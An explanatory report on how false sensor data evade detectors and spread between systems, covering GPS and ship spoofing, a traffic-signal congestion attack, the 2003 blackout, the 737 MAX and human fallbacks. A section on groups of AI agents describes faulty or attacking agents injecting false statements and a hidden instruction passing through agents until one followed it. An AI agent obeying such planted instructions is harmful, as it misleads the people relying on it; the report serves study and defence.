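Where no good equations describe a system, engineers can train a detector on normal data and have it flag anything that doesn't fit the pattern. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) points out that when such a detector is used in tracking a moving object, false readings will pass if they follow a different normal route, because the training data include many normal routes. The resulting error can be as large as the distance between the real route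 and the false one.

Fang and colleagues add a check that compares new readings with the object's expected position, based on the data the system has accepted so far. They simulated 50 sensors with up to 40 under attack. If the attacker didn't know about the check, the system was as accurate as one given a list of the false sensors. If the attacker knew about it and kept the false readings just inside the accepted range, the error was about 3.8 times as large. A second check, which looks for too many readings bunched near the edge of that range, removed nearly all of the extra error.

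They then let the attacker adapt to the second check as well. With one choice of settings, the error was about twice that of the fully informed system. Those settings also made the system 1.8 times less accurate when nobody was attacking, because it rejected more genuine readings. With stricter settings, an attacker who always pushed in the same direction could still cause slow drift, raising the error to about 1.5 times its original level after 70,000 steps and 3.2 times after 300,000.

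The slow growth is encouraging, and the system tolerated a false majority because it relied on its own prediction instead of a vote. But that prediction has to start from good data and stay accurate, and the results come from simulations in which the noise behaves as the designers assumed. The results suggest that a detector can remain useful against an attacker who knows how it works, if its designers have calculated the worst attack and accept some loss of accuracy in normal use.

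### Secret signals and fingerprints

To guard against replayed readings, an operator can add small random changes to the commands and check that the readings respond to them. A recording made earlier won't contain the right response.

Noise makes a weak test signal slow to detect. Like the steady shift described earlier, a signal one tenth the size of the sensor's typical random error takes about 900 readings to recognise. A signal five times as strong takes about 36, but it disturbs the plant five times as much, all day, even when no one is attacking.

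Anand and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this disturbance. One filter distorts the data before they cross the network, and a matching filter restores them at the other end. An attacker who doesn't know the filters can't predict how altered data will look once restored, and the operator can keep changing the filters to keep them secret. Both methods depend on what the attacker can learn. Anand and colleagues note that an attacker who knows the system completely and controls both the commands and the readings can make an attack provably undetectable.

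A sensor's own noise can also help identify it, because small manufacturing differences give each device a slightly different pattern. In an experiment listed by CPS-VO, an online archive of research on computer-controlled equipment, researchers trained software to recognise these patterns at two test plants, one for water treatment and one for water distribution. The software identified many of the sensors with more than 90% accuracy and caught attacks designed to raise no alarm in statistical detectors. This is a success against data that someone has replaced on the network, but an accuracy of 90% could still mean many false alarms if the software makes a decision every few minutes.

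Like signatures, secret filters and noise patterns are unlikely to reveal an ice pack held against a thermometer.

### Physical cross-checks and different receivers

A physical cross-check compares related quantities, so it can expose false data that enter at the sensor. Anand and colleagues give the example of an electric motor, whose speed limits the torque it can produce. Falsifying only the speed may create a combination the motor cannot produce, so the attacker has to falsify the torque too. Additional sensors can make a hidden attack harder, even if they are unprotected, because the attacker has to keep more readings consistent.

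A cross-check can sometimes guarantee a limit on how wrong a manipulated reading can be without triggering an alarm. Suppose an aircraft's inertial unit drifts by at most two nautical miles an hour and takes no corrections from GPS, and the operator sets an alarm for when the two positions separate faster than that. A false GPS position can then be wrong by at most the permitted gap plus the inertial unit's own error without triggering the alarm. Together these allow four nautical miles of error for each hour since the inertial position was last known to be right, or about 1.2 kilometres after ten minutes and 7.4 kilometres after an hour. This may be enough over an ocean but is useless for landing, where the aircraft needs a more precise independent source such as a radio beacon.

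Receivers that use several satellite systems on two frequencies would also make spoofing harder, because the attacker would have to counterfeit more signals and keep them consistent. Murphy expects the first standard suitable for certifying such receivers in aircraft in early 2027. Antennas that can weaken signals from a particular direction could also help, since signals from a transmitter on the ground arrive from a different direction than a satellite's. Work on a joint standard for these antennas is only beginning, and protecting the integrity of the position while the antenna adjusts itself is a major unsolved problem. Murphy gives no detection rates for either technology and expects aircraft will still sometimes have to switch to other sources of position and time.

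## Do errors grow or fade as they pass between systems?

A false reading that nobody detects usually has to pass through several other systems before it hurts anyone. Any of them may smooth it out, override it with better data, or not need it at that moment. If errors usually fade like this, builders can concentrate protection on the systems closest to the sensor, and redundancy there may be enough. If errors usually grow, a deviation too small for any detector can become a large error in a decision several systems away. Builders would then need physical limits or assured data wherever a decision can do harm.

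An error can grow in size, as when a small mistake about a car's speed becomes a large mistake about where the car will be. It can also stay the same size but mislead more systems. If each misled system misleads 0.5 others on average, a false reading that starts by misleading one system will mislead an average of two in total. With an average of 0.9 the total is ten, and above one the error can keep spreading until no systems are left to mislead. Nobody seems to have measured this average for a real network, so the evidence comes from simulations, laboratory experiments and a few well-documented incidents.

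### Inside one vehicle

A self-driving car processes its sensor data in steps. Detection software finds objects, tracking software links the detections from one frame to the next, and prediction software estimates where each object is heading. A planner then chooses what the car should do. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined how far errors travel along this chain in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*. They selected 121 papers on attacks and defences for cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, two experts separately drew a graph of the errors it causes, from the sensor to the physical result, then resolved their differences. Each link in the graph has a condition that must hold for the error to pass on.

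Errors usually fade between the sensor and the planner when, for example, a LiDAR attack creates a car that isn't there. The planner brakes hard only if the false car appears very close. Nearby objects return a dense cloud of points that is hard to counterfeit, and doing so within about 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors.

A false car further away can still cause braking if it seems to move. Suppose the real car is travelling at 15 metres a second, and the false one appears 40 metres ahead in the next lane, moving forward at 5 metres a second and drifting towards the real car's lane at 0.9. In four seconds, both cars would be 60 metres ahead of the real car's starting point, and the false one would have moved 3.6 metres sideways, about one lane's width. The prediction software predicts a collision, and the planner brakes. At ten frames a second the sideways drift is only 9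 centimetres per frame, but the software extends it over four seconds, which puts the false car in the real car's path.

The obstacle on this path is that the false car must persist across frames. If the attack has an independent 90% chance of working in each frame, it works in ten consecutive frames only 35% of the time. But tracking software is built to tolerate gaps, because real detectors sometimes miss real cars. If the tracker accepts one missing frame in ten, the attacker's chance rises to 74%. It also discards false objects that appear in only one frame, so whether it helps or hinders an attacker depends on how long the attack can last.

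Zhang and colleagues found many other places where errors stop. An object that has vanished from the LiDAR data may still be visible to the camera, but of the 59 attacks on detection or positioning, researchers had tested only 4 against a car that combines its sensors. Some attacks do defeat such combinations, as the tests on Apollo showed. Another published attack makes a parked car seem about to pull out, but Apollo may not predict the movement of an object that is hardly moving, in which case the error would end there. Other errors do harm only in particular scenes. A car that misreads a stop sign is in danger if another car is crossing, and late detection of an obstacle matters only at certain relative speeds.

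*Analysis of Autonomous Driving Software to Low-Level Sensor Cyber Attacks* (2025) supports the point that the effect of a sensor error depends on the driving scene. In more than 1,000 simulations, researchers disturbed the sensor that measures a car's steering angle. Safety violations and unfinished journeys increased with the noise, but the car behaved differently in each of the three driving scenarios, so testing one would have revealed little about the other two.

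Feedback control removes many brief errors, but it corrects mistakes in what the equipment does much better than mistakes in what it measures. Suppose a false speed reading makes a cruise control apply full power for a fifth of a second. A car that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared gains about 2 kilometres an hour, and the controller removes the extra speed once the readings are right. But if the reading stays 10% too low, the controller will hold the car at 111 kilometres an hour instead of 100, because it adjusts the speed until the false reading matches the set speed.

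Errors about the car's own position spread most widely inside the vehicle. The software uses that position to place everything else on the map, so a mistake in it shifts every other road user. Zhang and colleagues tested this on recorded drives. In one case, a position error of less than a metre led the software to predict that a correctly detected and tracked vehicle would accelerate towards the car. In another test, they made the software label a nearby car as a motorcycle for half a second. The tracker dropped that car and its history, and for a time the system made no prediction for it. These are hand-picked examples, and a recording can't show whether the self-driving car would have swerved or braked.

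The graphs are more useful for showing where an error could pass than how often it does, because the conditions on the links are mostly yes-or-no judgements. Fifteen researchers checked the graphs, each for a paper they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each aspect of accuracy, but only 53% thought the graphs dealt adequately with uncertainty.

The survey also doesn't cover attacks over a network or cars that use a single neural network to turn camera images into steering. The second omission is becoming more important because companies such as Wayve and Tesla now build cars this way. These cars have no separate trackers and predictors between which an error could fade or grow, and the survey's findings don't show what would happen to an error instead.

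### One car and a set of traffic lights

In a network attack, a false report can affect systems outside the vehicle that sent it. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) studied traffic lights that plan their green phases from the positions and speeds that approaching cars transmit. The system, sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, cut total delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions in Arizona and California. Cars sign their messages, so an attacker can't pose as another vehicle. Chen and colleagues assumed one attacker, perhaps parked at a nearby petrol station, whose car signs its messages correctly but reports a false position and speed.

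They first simulated an ordinary junction and froze the traffic at 873 moments when the system was about to make a plan. For each moment, they tried every possible false report from the one car and kept the worst. With all cars connected and the default settings, the worst report raised the total delay by 68% on average. This more than cancelled the system's 26.6% reduction in delay, leaving 23% more delay than without the system (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234).

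One car among a hundred had so much influence because the planner looked only two stages ahead. Its developers set that limit because the roadside computer has only a few seconds to make each plan. Within two stages, each light turns green only once, so if a car reports a very late arrival, the plan has to get it through in that one green phase or not at all. The planner therefore held the light green for a car that wasn't coming while everyone else waited. When Chen and colleagues let the planner look five stages ahead, it could leave the late car for the next green phase, and the added delay fell to 11.5%.

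But the longer plan made things much worse when some cars didn't transmit. The system then has to estimate how many of those cars are waiting. It takes the furthest transmitting car that has stopped as the end of the queue and fills the lane in front of it with imaginary cars, one every 6.56 metres. A single false report of a car standing 200 metres back in an empty lane therefore creates a queue of about 30 cars.

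To see how this would build up, Chen and colleagues simulated a real junction, using traffic they had filmed and counted there one afternoon. The attacker sent false reports for an hour, choosing from a set of options small enough for a laptop to test in time.

| Share of cars that transmit | Extra delay, planning two stages ahead | Extra delay, planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 5% |
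| 75% | 62% | 182% |
| 50% | 64% | 193% |
| 25% | 46% | 133% |

A single round of false data increased total delay by only about 34% in the mixed traffic with five-stage planning. Over an hour the effect was four to five times larger, because the planner kept delaying the same real cars to let imaginary ones through. The queue to turn left outgrew its lane and blocked the straight-ahead lanes, which then filled up too. In one run, 22% of the cars that arrived during the jam took more than seven minutes to make a journey that normally takes half a minute.

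Separate hardware enforced minimum and maximum lengths for the green phases throughout. This limited how much any one false report could change the lights, but it did not affect how long the queues grew over an hour. A physical limit on each action therefore does not necessarily limit the combined effect of many actions.

These results come from simulations of one controller design, with an attacker who had studied it. The US government has since dropped its plan to require such transmitters in new cars, so the results for mixed traffic are more relevant. The planner also had nothing to check the attacker's reports against. Chen and colleagues point out that many junctions already have detectors buried at the stop line, which could show that a lane is empty when the attacker reports it full of cars.

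### Ships that broadcast a false position

A much larger case has existed outside the laboratory since 2026. A ship's GPS receiver supplies the ship's position to the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which international rules require on passenger ships and on vessels above 300 gross tons. AIS broadcasts the position to other ships, shore stations and satellites. If the receiver accepts a counterfeit signal, the ship's transmitter broadcasts the false position to all of them.

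The United States attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Over the next 24 hours, interference affected more than 1,100 ships in the Gulf, according to Windward's *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf*. Windward, which sells analysis of ship movements, estimates that about 10,000 vessels operate there at any time, so roughly one in nine was affected. Their reported positions included an airport, a nuclear power station and dry land in Iran. False positions like these are a sign of spoofing, though Windward calls all of the interference jamming. By 7 March, Windward counted more than 1,650 affected ships in a day, 55% more than a week earlier. That increase implies about 1,065 ships on the first day, and the later article says "nearly 1,100", so the original figure of more than 1,100 may be slightly high.

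The error in each position didn't grow as it passed between systems, but many more parties received it. Nearby crews saw ships in the wrong place on their displays. Some tankers appeared to have called at Iranian ports, which can set off sanctions alerts at banks, insurers and charterers that have no part in navigating the ship. JMIC (2026), a naval information centre that advises merchant ships in the region, warned in March that its counts of ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz could miss vessels whose satellite navigation was disrupted.

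The number of wrong decisions that followed is harder to determine. Windward describes false alerts as a risk but doesn't count the shipments banks delayed or the ships that changed course because of them. Traffic through the strait fell by about a third on the first day, but the war alone could explain that.

Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, looked for the same pattern worldwide, using data on more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They first searched for movements that no ship could make, such as speeds above 60 knots or a jump of more than 5 kilometres from the expected track. They then looked for places where this happened to several ships together, because a spoofer affects everything within range, unlike a broken transmitter, which affects one ship.

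They found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships and 31 places where such episodes recurred. The evidence for spoofing was strong in at least 22 of those places. One was the Strait of Hormuz, more than a year before the war, and another was the part of the Red Sea where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in May 2025.

The median episode lasted 40 minutes, and only 68 went on for more than a day. The method excludes anything under 30 minutes, so the median mainly reflects where Raymaker and colleagues set the limit and is not good evidence that false positions soon fade. The average is much longer, at about 1 hour 45 minutes, because a few long episodes make up a large part of the total. The method also misses slow drifts of less than 5 kilometres, which could be the most dangerous kind near a coast.

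The choice of limit also affects the number of ships counted. In the busiest month, the hotspot in the Gulf of Mexico contained 13 affected ships by the strict test and 1,196 if a single impossible position was enough to count a ship. Raymaker and colleagues describe their totals as a lower bound. AIS data record only the first step, from the receiver to the broadcast, so they don't show who believed the broadcast.

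### The blackout of August 2003

Investigators have traced the later steps in much more detail for the power cut that affected about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario on 14 August 2003. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004), by the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, gives the sequence of events.

Shortly after noon, the computer that estimated the state of the grid for the Midwest's regional coordinator stopped producing a usable solution. A power line in Indiana had gone out of service, but the computer still listed it as working, so its estimate no longer fitted the meter readings. In effect the error was detected, but the coordinator was left with no estimate at all. An analyst corrected the line's status but forgot to switch the automatic calculation back on. By the time someone noticed, another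 line had failed without the computer being updated, and the estimate failed again. The coordinator had no reliable picture of the grid for most of the afternoon.

At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software at FirstEnergy, a power company in Ohio, stopped working without any sign that it had. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. A backup computer took over the stalled program and also failed within 15 minutes. When a neighbouring company rang to ask about a line that had briefly tripped, FirstEnergy's staff had no alarm to confirm it and did not follow up.

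Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's main lines sagged into overgrown trees and shut off, though each had been carrying less than its rated load. The power moved to smaller lines, and more than a dozen of those failed. Just before 4:06, a relay disconnected another main line because the current was high and the voltage low, as they would be in a short circuit. The measurements were correct, but there was no short circuit, and the relay's rule for interpreting them was wrong for an overloaded grid. Similar relays then cut off line after line, and within about seven minutes more than 500 generating units had stopped.

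The Task Force thought that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last main line tripped could have prevented the cascade. The blackout eventually took out 61,800 megawatts, 41 times as much. An overload on the power lines grew while the wrong line status and the silent alarms kept people from acting, but those errors didn't themselves multiply from computer to computer. The case is therefore stronger evidence about the effects of lost information than about the spread of false values.

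The cascade also stopped. The Task Force explains that voltage and current swings weakened with distance. Regions with many high-voltage lines could absorb the remaining swings, and some areas had already disconnected from the rest of the grid with enough generation to supply their own customers. The automatic disconnections that spread the blackout through Ohio and Michigan also protected equipment, which is one reason operators could restore most of the supply within days instead of having to replace burnt-out generators.

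### A false news report

On 23 April 2013, shortly after 1 p.m. New York time, hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share prices fell almost at once, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost nearly 1%. Reuters put the temporary loss at $136.5 billion. Staff at the agency and the White House quickly denied the story, and prices had recovered nearly all of their losses about six minutes after the post.

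Tero Karppi and Kate Crawford discuss the episode in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* (2016). Some trading firms use software that scans news and social media for words such as "explosion". This software may have sold shares before anyone had read the post. Other programs, and people, could then have sold because prices were falling. How much each contributed isn't known.

The market recovered quickly in large part because the claim was easy to check. Dozens of reporters were at the White House and could see that nothing had exploded. Markets, unlike power grids or road junctions, also let people profit from correcting an error, because a trader who doubts the story can buy shares while they are briefly too cheap.

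Some investors lost money even though prices recovered. An investor who sold $1 million of shares 1% below their earlier price and bought them back after the recovery lost about $10,000, which another trader gained. A false signal can also cause harm in a physical system, such as a collision, even if the system returns to normal within minutes, but nobody gains from that harm.

### Groups of AI agents

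Text can also carry errors between AI agents. OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists cascading failures as a separate risk in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025). The term covers any single fault that spreads from agent to agent and builds up into wider harm. Several research teams have deliberately introduced a fault into a group of agents and measured the result.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent in a team introduce mistakes while the team wrote code, solved mathematical problems, translated texts or judged them. They compared a chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next, with a group of equals and with a hierarchy, in which one agent directs others that also talk to each other. The hierarchy lost 5.5% of its performance, and the other two lost 10.5% and 23.7%. Letting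 agents challenge what they received, or adding an agent solely to inspect messages, repaired up to 96.4% of the faulty agent's errors.

*NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. In its experiments, attacking agents fed false statements, bias or harmful content into networks of different shapes, and networks with more connections were more vulnerable. Performance fell by 29.7% in a star network, where a central agent links all the others. Agents were safer the further they were, on average, from the attackers. False facts could take over a whole network, but agents mostly resisted harmful or biased material, probably because their developers had trained them to refuse it.

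The two results are compatible if links carry corrections as well as errors. An agent that receives faulty code can run it or work through it, so more contact with other agents means more chances to catch the mistake. But if an agent can't check a false statement, it has only the sender's confidence to go by, and more contact means more exposure to errors. Similarly, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that moderately sparse networks usually did best, because they held back errors and still let useful information through.

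Agents that run on the same language model may also miss the same errors, like backup computers with identical software. A chain of five agents that each catch half of all errors would let about 3% through if the agents missed errors independently, but 50% if they all missed the same ones.

Some errors pass through systems that don't act on them. In the CaMeL experiment with job applicants, the hidden instruction passed through two agents that ignored it before reaching one that followed it. Someone watching only the first two agents' actions would have thought the instruction had faded.

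These experiments use small groups and tasks with known answers, mostly on models that developers have since replaced. They show that the shape of a network can matter a great deal, but the percentages are less likely to carry over to agents that run for weeks, keep memories and control equipment.

### Features that favoured growth or fading

Errors tended to fade where the receiving system had its own source of information about the same facts. A camera could detect the car that the LiDAR had lost, and reporters could see the White House. The traffic lights had no other source of information about the attacker's car, and the error grew. A second source didn't help if nobody consulted it, as the telephone call to FirstEnergy shows.

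Errors tended to grow in software that infers more than it has measured. The false car's small sideways movement led one system to predict a collision four seconds ahead, and a single car reported as stationary led the traffic lights to infer a queue of 30. Engineers add such inferences because a car that couldn't anticipate anything would drive badly. But before an accident happens, they can work out how much each inference's output changes if one input is wrong by a given amount, and cap that change. The traffic lights, for example, could have added at most five inferred cars for one real one.

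Spare capacity mattered at least as much as anything in the software. The same false reports would have done little at an empty junction, where a badly timed green light delays nobody. The 2003 grid could survive the loss of any one main line but not of three. An error that repeats faster than the system recovers will eventually use up the spare capacity, which is how an hour of false reports did several times the damage of a single report.

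These cases don't show how often errors grow or fade. They are also a biased sample, because investigators study errors that grew and researchers publish attacks that worked. If 999 of 1,000 false readings faded and one blacked out a region, only the blackout would be recorded. Even if errors rarely grew, an attacker would choose false readings that do.

To replace these impressions with a measurement, operators would have to trace individual false readings and record which systems received each one, which changed their output, and which of those changes were wrong. The key figure is the average number of other systems that each misled system misleads, and whether it is above or below one. If the numbers vary as random counts usually do, telling an average of 0.9 from an average of 1 would take about 400 traced cases. A shipping or aviation authority could collect that many in a busy region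 within weeks, but only if the different owners of the ships, aircraft, shore stations and insurers' systems kept compatible records and shared them.

The closest thing to such a record is the log that air traffic controllers kept near one conflict zone in 2024. Errors seem to have faded strongly there, since only about two aircraft deviated from their clearances for every 100 reports of interference. Much of that fading was due to the controllers, who had to direct the aircraft themselves in about a fifth of the cases. It therefore depended on having enough controllers with working radar and time to spare.

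## Can people and backup systems take over?

The controllers who steered those aircraft were a fallback, meaning the person, procedure or simpler system that takes over when the main one can't be trusted. Many safety arguments rely on a fallback as the last resort. A designer who can't rule out false data or show that errors will fade can still write that the pilot will switch off the automation or that the ship's officers will navigate by radar. Builders can accept imperfect data if people and backups can do this reliably, but if they often can't, many systems have less protection than their designers claim.

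A takeover works only if someone notices the problem, works out roughly what is wrong, has an alternative that doesn't depend on the false data, and finishes before harm becomes unavoidable. If each of these conditions holds in 95% of emergencies, independently of the others, the takeover succeeds in only about 81%. An attacker can lower that figure by acting when there is little time to respond.

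### The Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, the stall-protection software described earlier, relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, with the crew as its backup. Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would notice the nose dropping and correct it. According to the US House Transportation Committee's final report on the aircraft (2020), federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds in a company simulator and called the result "catastrophic". MCAS could move the tailplane by 2.5 degrees in a little over nine seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face the full movement.

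In a 2019 report on the assumptions behind Boeing's safety assessment, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the company had simulated the unwanted tailplane movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. The test pilots therefore never faced the other alerts that the same failure sets off.

On Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who countered it less. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people. The crew could have stopped MCAS by cutting power to the tailplane's electric motor, but they never did, and Boeing hadn't described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

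Another crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft a day earlier. With a third pilot in the cockpit, they cut the power after several minutes and landed safely. They left both the shaking column and the remedy out of their log entry, so the next crew had to work out the problem from scratch.

After that accident, Boeing told pilots which switches to use to turn off the electric trim. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019, about half a minute after MCAS first acted. This was the right remedy, but they then had to move the tailplane by turning a wheel by hand. The engines were still near take-off power, and the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel far enough. The electric trim came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

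### Lost at sea with a false position

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025, on its way from Sudan, and remained aground for more than five weeks. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the ship-tracking firm Pole Star Global concluded that fake signals had given the crew false positions. The firm calls this jamming, but sending fake signals is spoofing. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* adds that the ship's operator, MSC, had not publicly confirmed the cause. Spoofing is probably the explanation, but the evidence comes mainly from firms that analyse tracking data.

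The false positions were obviously wrong. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that one was about 80 kilometres inland. Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, by a researcher who has interviewed mariners about such incidents, says that the ship seemed to jump hundreds of miles south and that the crew became disoriented. If so, the crew had good reason to distrust GPS, but they still needed another way to find their position. A ship moving at 12 knots covers about 370 metres a minute, so a crew heading for a shoal 2 kilometres away has just over five minutes to do this.

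Radar and compass bearings on landmarks can provide that position, but Inside GNSS reports that crews often don't check GPS against them. The crew might also have had advance warning, since the same spoofing pattern appears at the same location in data from January 2025, but Raymaker and colleagues published this finding only after the accident.

Ships near Los Angeles all reached port safely despite a similar disturbance. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, describe an hour on 29 January 2026 when seven ships approaching port reported GPS outages by radio. One ship's reported speed briefly exceeded 100 knots. The weather was clear, the largest jumps lasted only minutes, and a traffic service on shore was listening.

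Most crews seem to cope. Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind* reports that the head of Britain's Royal Institute of Navigation counted two groundings and one collision from satellite-navigation interference in 2025, and put their total cost at close to $100 million. Three accidents is a small number compared with the thousands of ships affected. But many of those ships had open water around them, so the count is weak evidence of how crews would manage in a narrow channel.

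### The air ambulance in New Mexico

A crew can also lose GPS without receiving any false data. On 14 May 2026, a Beech King Air flying to collect a patient from Ruidoso, New Mexico, hit a mountain, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. The US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time. The crew knew they had lost GPS and told the controller, so this accident is evidence about the later steps of a takeover rather than about detecting spoofing.

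NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives the sequence:

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 00:00 | The pilot reports losing GPS and asks for a heading |
| 00:01 | The controller asks a supervisor to have the jamming stopped |
| About 00:05 | The supervisor contacts the military |
| 00:07 | The aircraft's position broadcasts return to their normal rate |
| 00:08 | The crew reports seeing Ruidoso, and the controller clears a visual approach |
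| About 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military it can resume jamming |
| 00:15 | The tracker records its last position, about 250 feet from the crash site |

The GPS signal returned about six minutes after the controller's request. The jamming then resumed because everyone thought the crew no longer needed GPS. A crew on a visual approach is responsible for avoiding terrain, but there was no moonlight, and mountains rising to 10,201 feet lay between this aircraft and the airport.

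The crew had earlier asked for the instrument landing system, which guides aircraft by radio beams from the ground and doesn't need GPS. But the airport's automatic weather station was out of service, and the charts prohibited both instrument approaches unless the crew had a local altimeter setting. The NTSB doesn't say whether the crew could have gotten one elsewhere. A backup can therefore be unavailable for a reason unrelated to the failure it is meant to cover.

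The controller was a shared backup too. Three other aircraft reported losing GPS during the same few minutes, and one needed help identifying a ground beacon. Another radio transmission blocked the King Air's first report that the town was in sight. If each aircraft needs two minutes of a controller's undivided attention, the last of four waits six minutes and the last of 20 waits 38. Jamming or spoofing can create this queue because it affects every aircraft in range at once.

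None of this establishes why the aircraft crashed. ABC News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026) quotes the retired airline pilot John Cox, who said that losing GPS shouldn't cause a crash and asked why anyone who could see the runway would fly into the mountain. One possible explanation is that the pilots could see the lit town but not the unlit mountain. The pilots had also received notice of the jamming. The Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026) says only that the jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation, not that it caused the accident.

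UT Radionavigation Lab's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) says the NTSB held jamming "as a factor", but the preliminary report makes no such finding. AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*, a later article, says the NTSB had still not determined a probable cause. ABC News expects the final report in 2027.

Todd Humphreys, who leads the Texas laboratory and has taken part in tests at the site, thinks the jamming was probably meant to protect aircraft. Some tests at the range use spoofed signals, and the Army surrounds them with jamming so that airliners lose GPS instead of following a false position. This is usually sensible because missing data are easier to recognise than false data, but it relies on every crew in range being able to manage without GPS.

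### Missile warnings that people stopped

Officers have recognised false warnings of nuclear attack several times. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a large Soviet missile launch. Someone had fed a training scenario into the live system. Fighters took off, but within minutes officers had checked the satellites and radars that supplied the warning system and found that none had detected a missile.

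On 3 June 1980, displays at US command posts showed missiles approaching, in numbers that kept changing and differed between posts. Bomber crews started their engines, but the sensors showed no missiles. The warning equipment constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty 46-cent chip was changing some of the zeros to twos. The false alarm recurred three days later while engineers were still looking for the cause.

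The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had less evidence to work with. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he didn't expect a real attack to begin with five missiles. He later said he was about 50% sure. Ground radars could confirm his judgment only minutes later. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust.

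The NORAD officers could check sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Petrov relied mainly on what he knew about nuclear strategy and the new system. All of them could wait for minutes without causing harm, whereas the 737 MAX crews had to act correctly while flying an aircraft that was pushing its nose down. Watching for missiles and judging warnings was also the officers' daily work, while no airline pilot had trained for a false MCAS activation.

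These cases are weaker evidence of human judgement than they seem, because no attack ever came, and someone who dismissed every warning automatically would also have been right each time. They show that people can reject a false alarm, but not whether the same people would have accepted a true one.

### Warnings that crews learn to ignore

False terrain warnings are dangerous because one may eventually be real. OPSGROUP advises crews entering a spoofing area to switch off the look-ahead terrain warning at cruising altitude if their procedures allow it. This is reasonable because an aircraft at 37,000 feet is above every mountain. But if the cabin loses pressure, the crew must descend quickly, perhaps over mountains, without that warning. The crew also has to remember to switch it back on. OPSGROUP suggests setting a reminder by location instead of time, since spoofing may have changed the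 aircraft's clock.

On approach, crews should expect more false look-ahead warnings but immediately obey the basic ones, which spoofing doesn't affect. However, the basic warnings rely on a radio altimeter that measures only straight down, so they can give very little notice of a steep slope ahead. When an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, its basic warning sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The crew responded but couldn't climb fast enough, and 159 people died.

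Disbelieving a real warning can be fatal, as a crash in Indonesia showed. On 9 May 2012 a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight approached Mount Salak in cloud. According to the Indonesian investigators, the look-ahead warning sounded 38 seconds before impact. The captain switched it off because he thought its terrain database was at fault, and all 45 people on board died. Simulations indicated that the aircraft would have cleared the mountain if the crew had responded within 24 seconds. No spoofing was involved, but crews who hear false warnings every week have a much stronger reason to make the same mistake.

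Studies give mixed results on how much false alarms erode trust. In 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton found that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. If crews did this when 1% of terrain warnings were real, they would ignore 99 of every 100 real ones. But in 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues found that about 45% of 495 collision alerts at five US air traffic centres were false, yet controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens and often notice a conflict before the alert. A crew in cloud can't see the mountain, so it would probably respond more like the people Bliss and colleagues studied.

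### Backups that fade from disuse

Even if a crew believes a warning, it needs another way to determine the aircraft's position. The US Federal Aviation Administration planned to reduce the number of beacons of its main navigation type from about 900 to about 590 by 2030. The remaining network should let an aircraft without GPS reach a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles, but it isn't meant to provide the dense coverage crews once had. OPSGROUP warns that beacons may be hundreds of miles apart in some areas where spoofing occurs.

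Crews in the United States get little practice at losing GPS unexpectedly. *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident* (Walsh, 2026) cites a pilots' association that counted 4 reported GPS disruptions over the mainland in 2020, 50 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In *Military GPS Interference Disrupts Airline Flights* (UT Radionavigation Lab, 2021), Humphreys remarked that people aren't good at staying alert for the 0.01% of the time when something fails.

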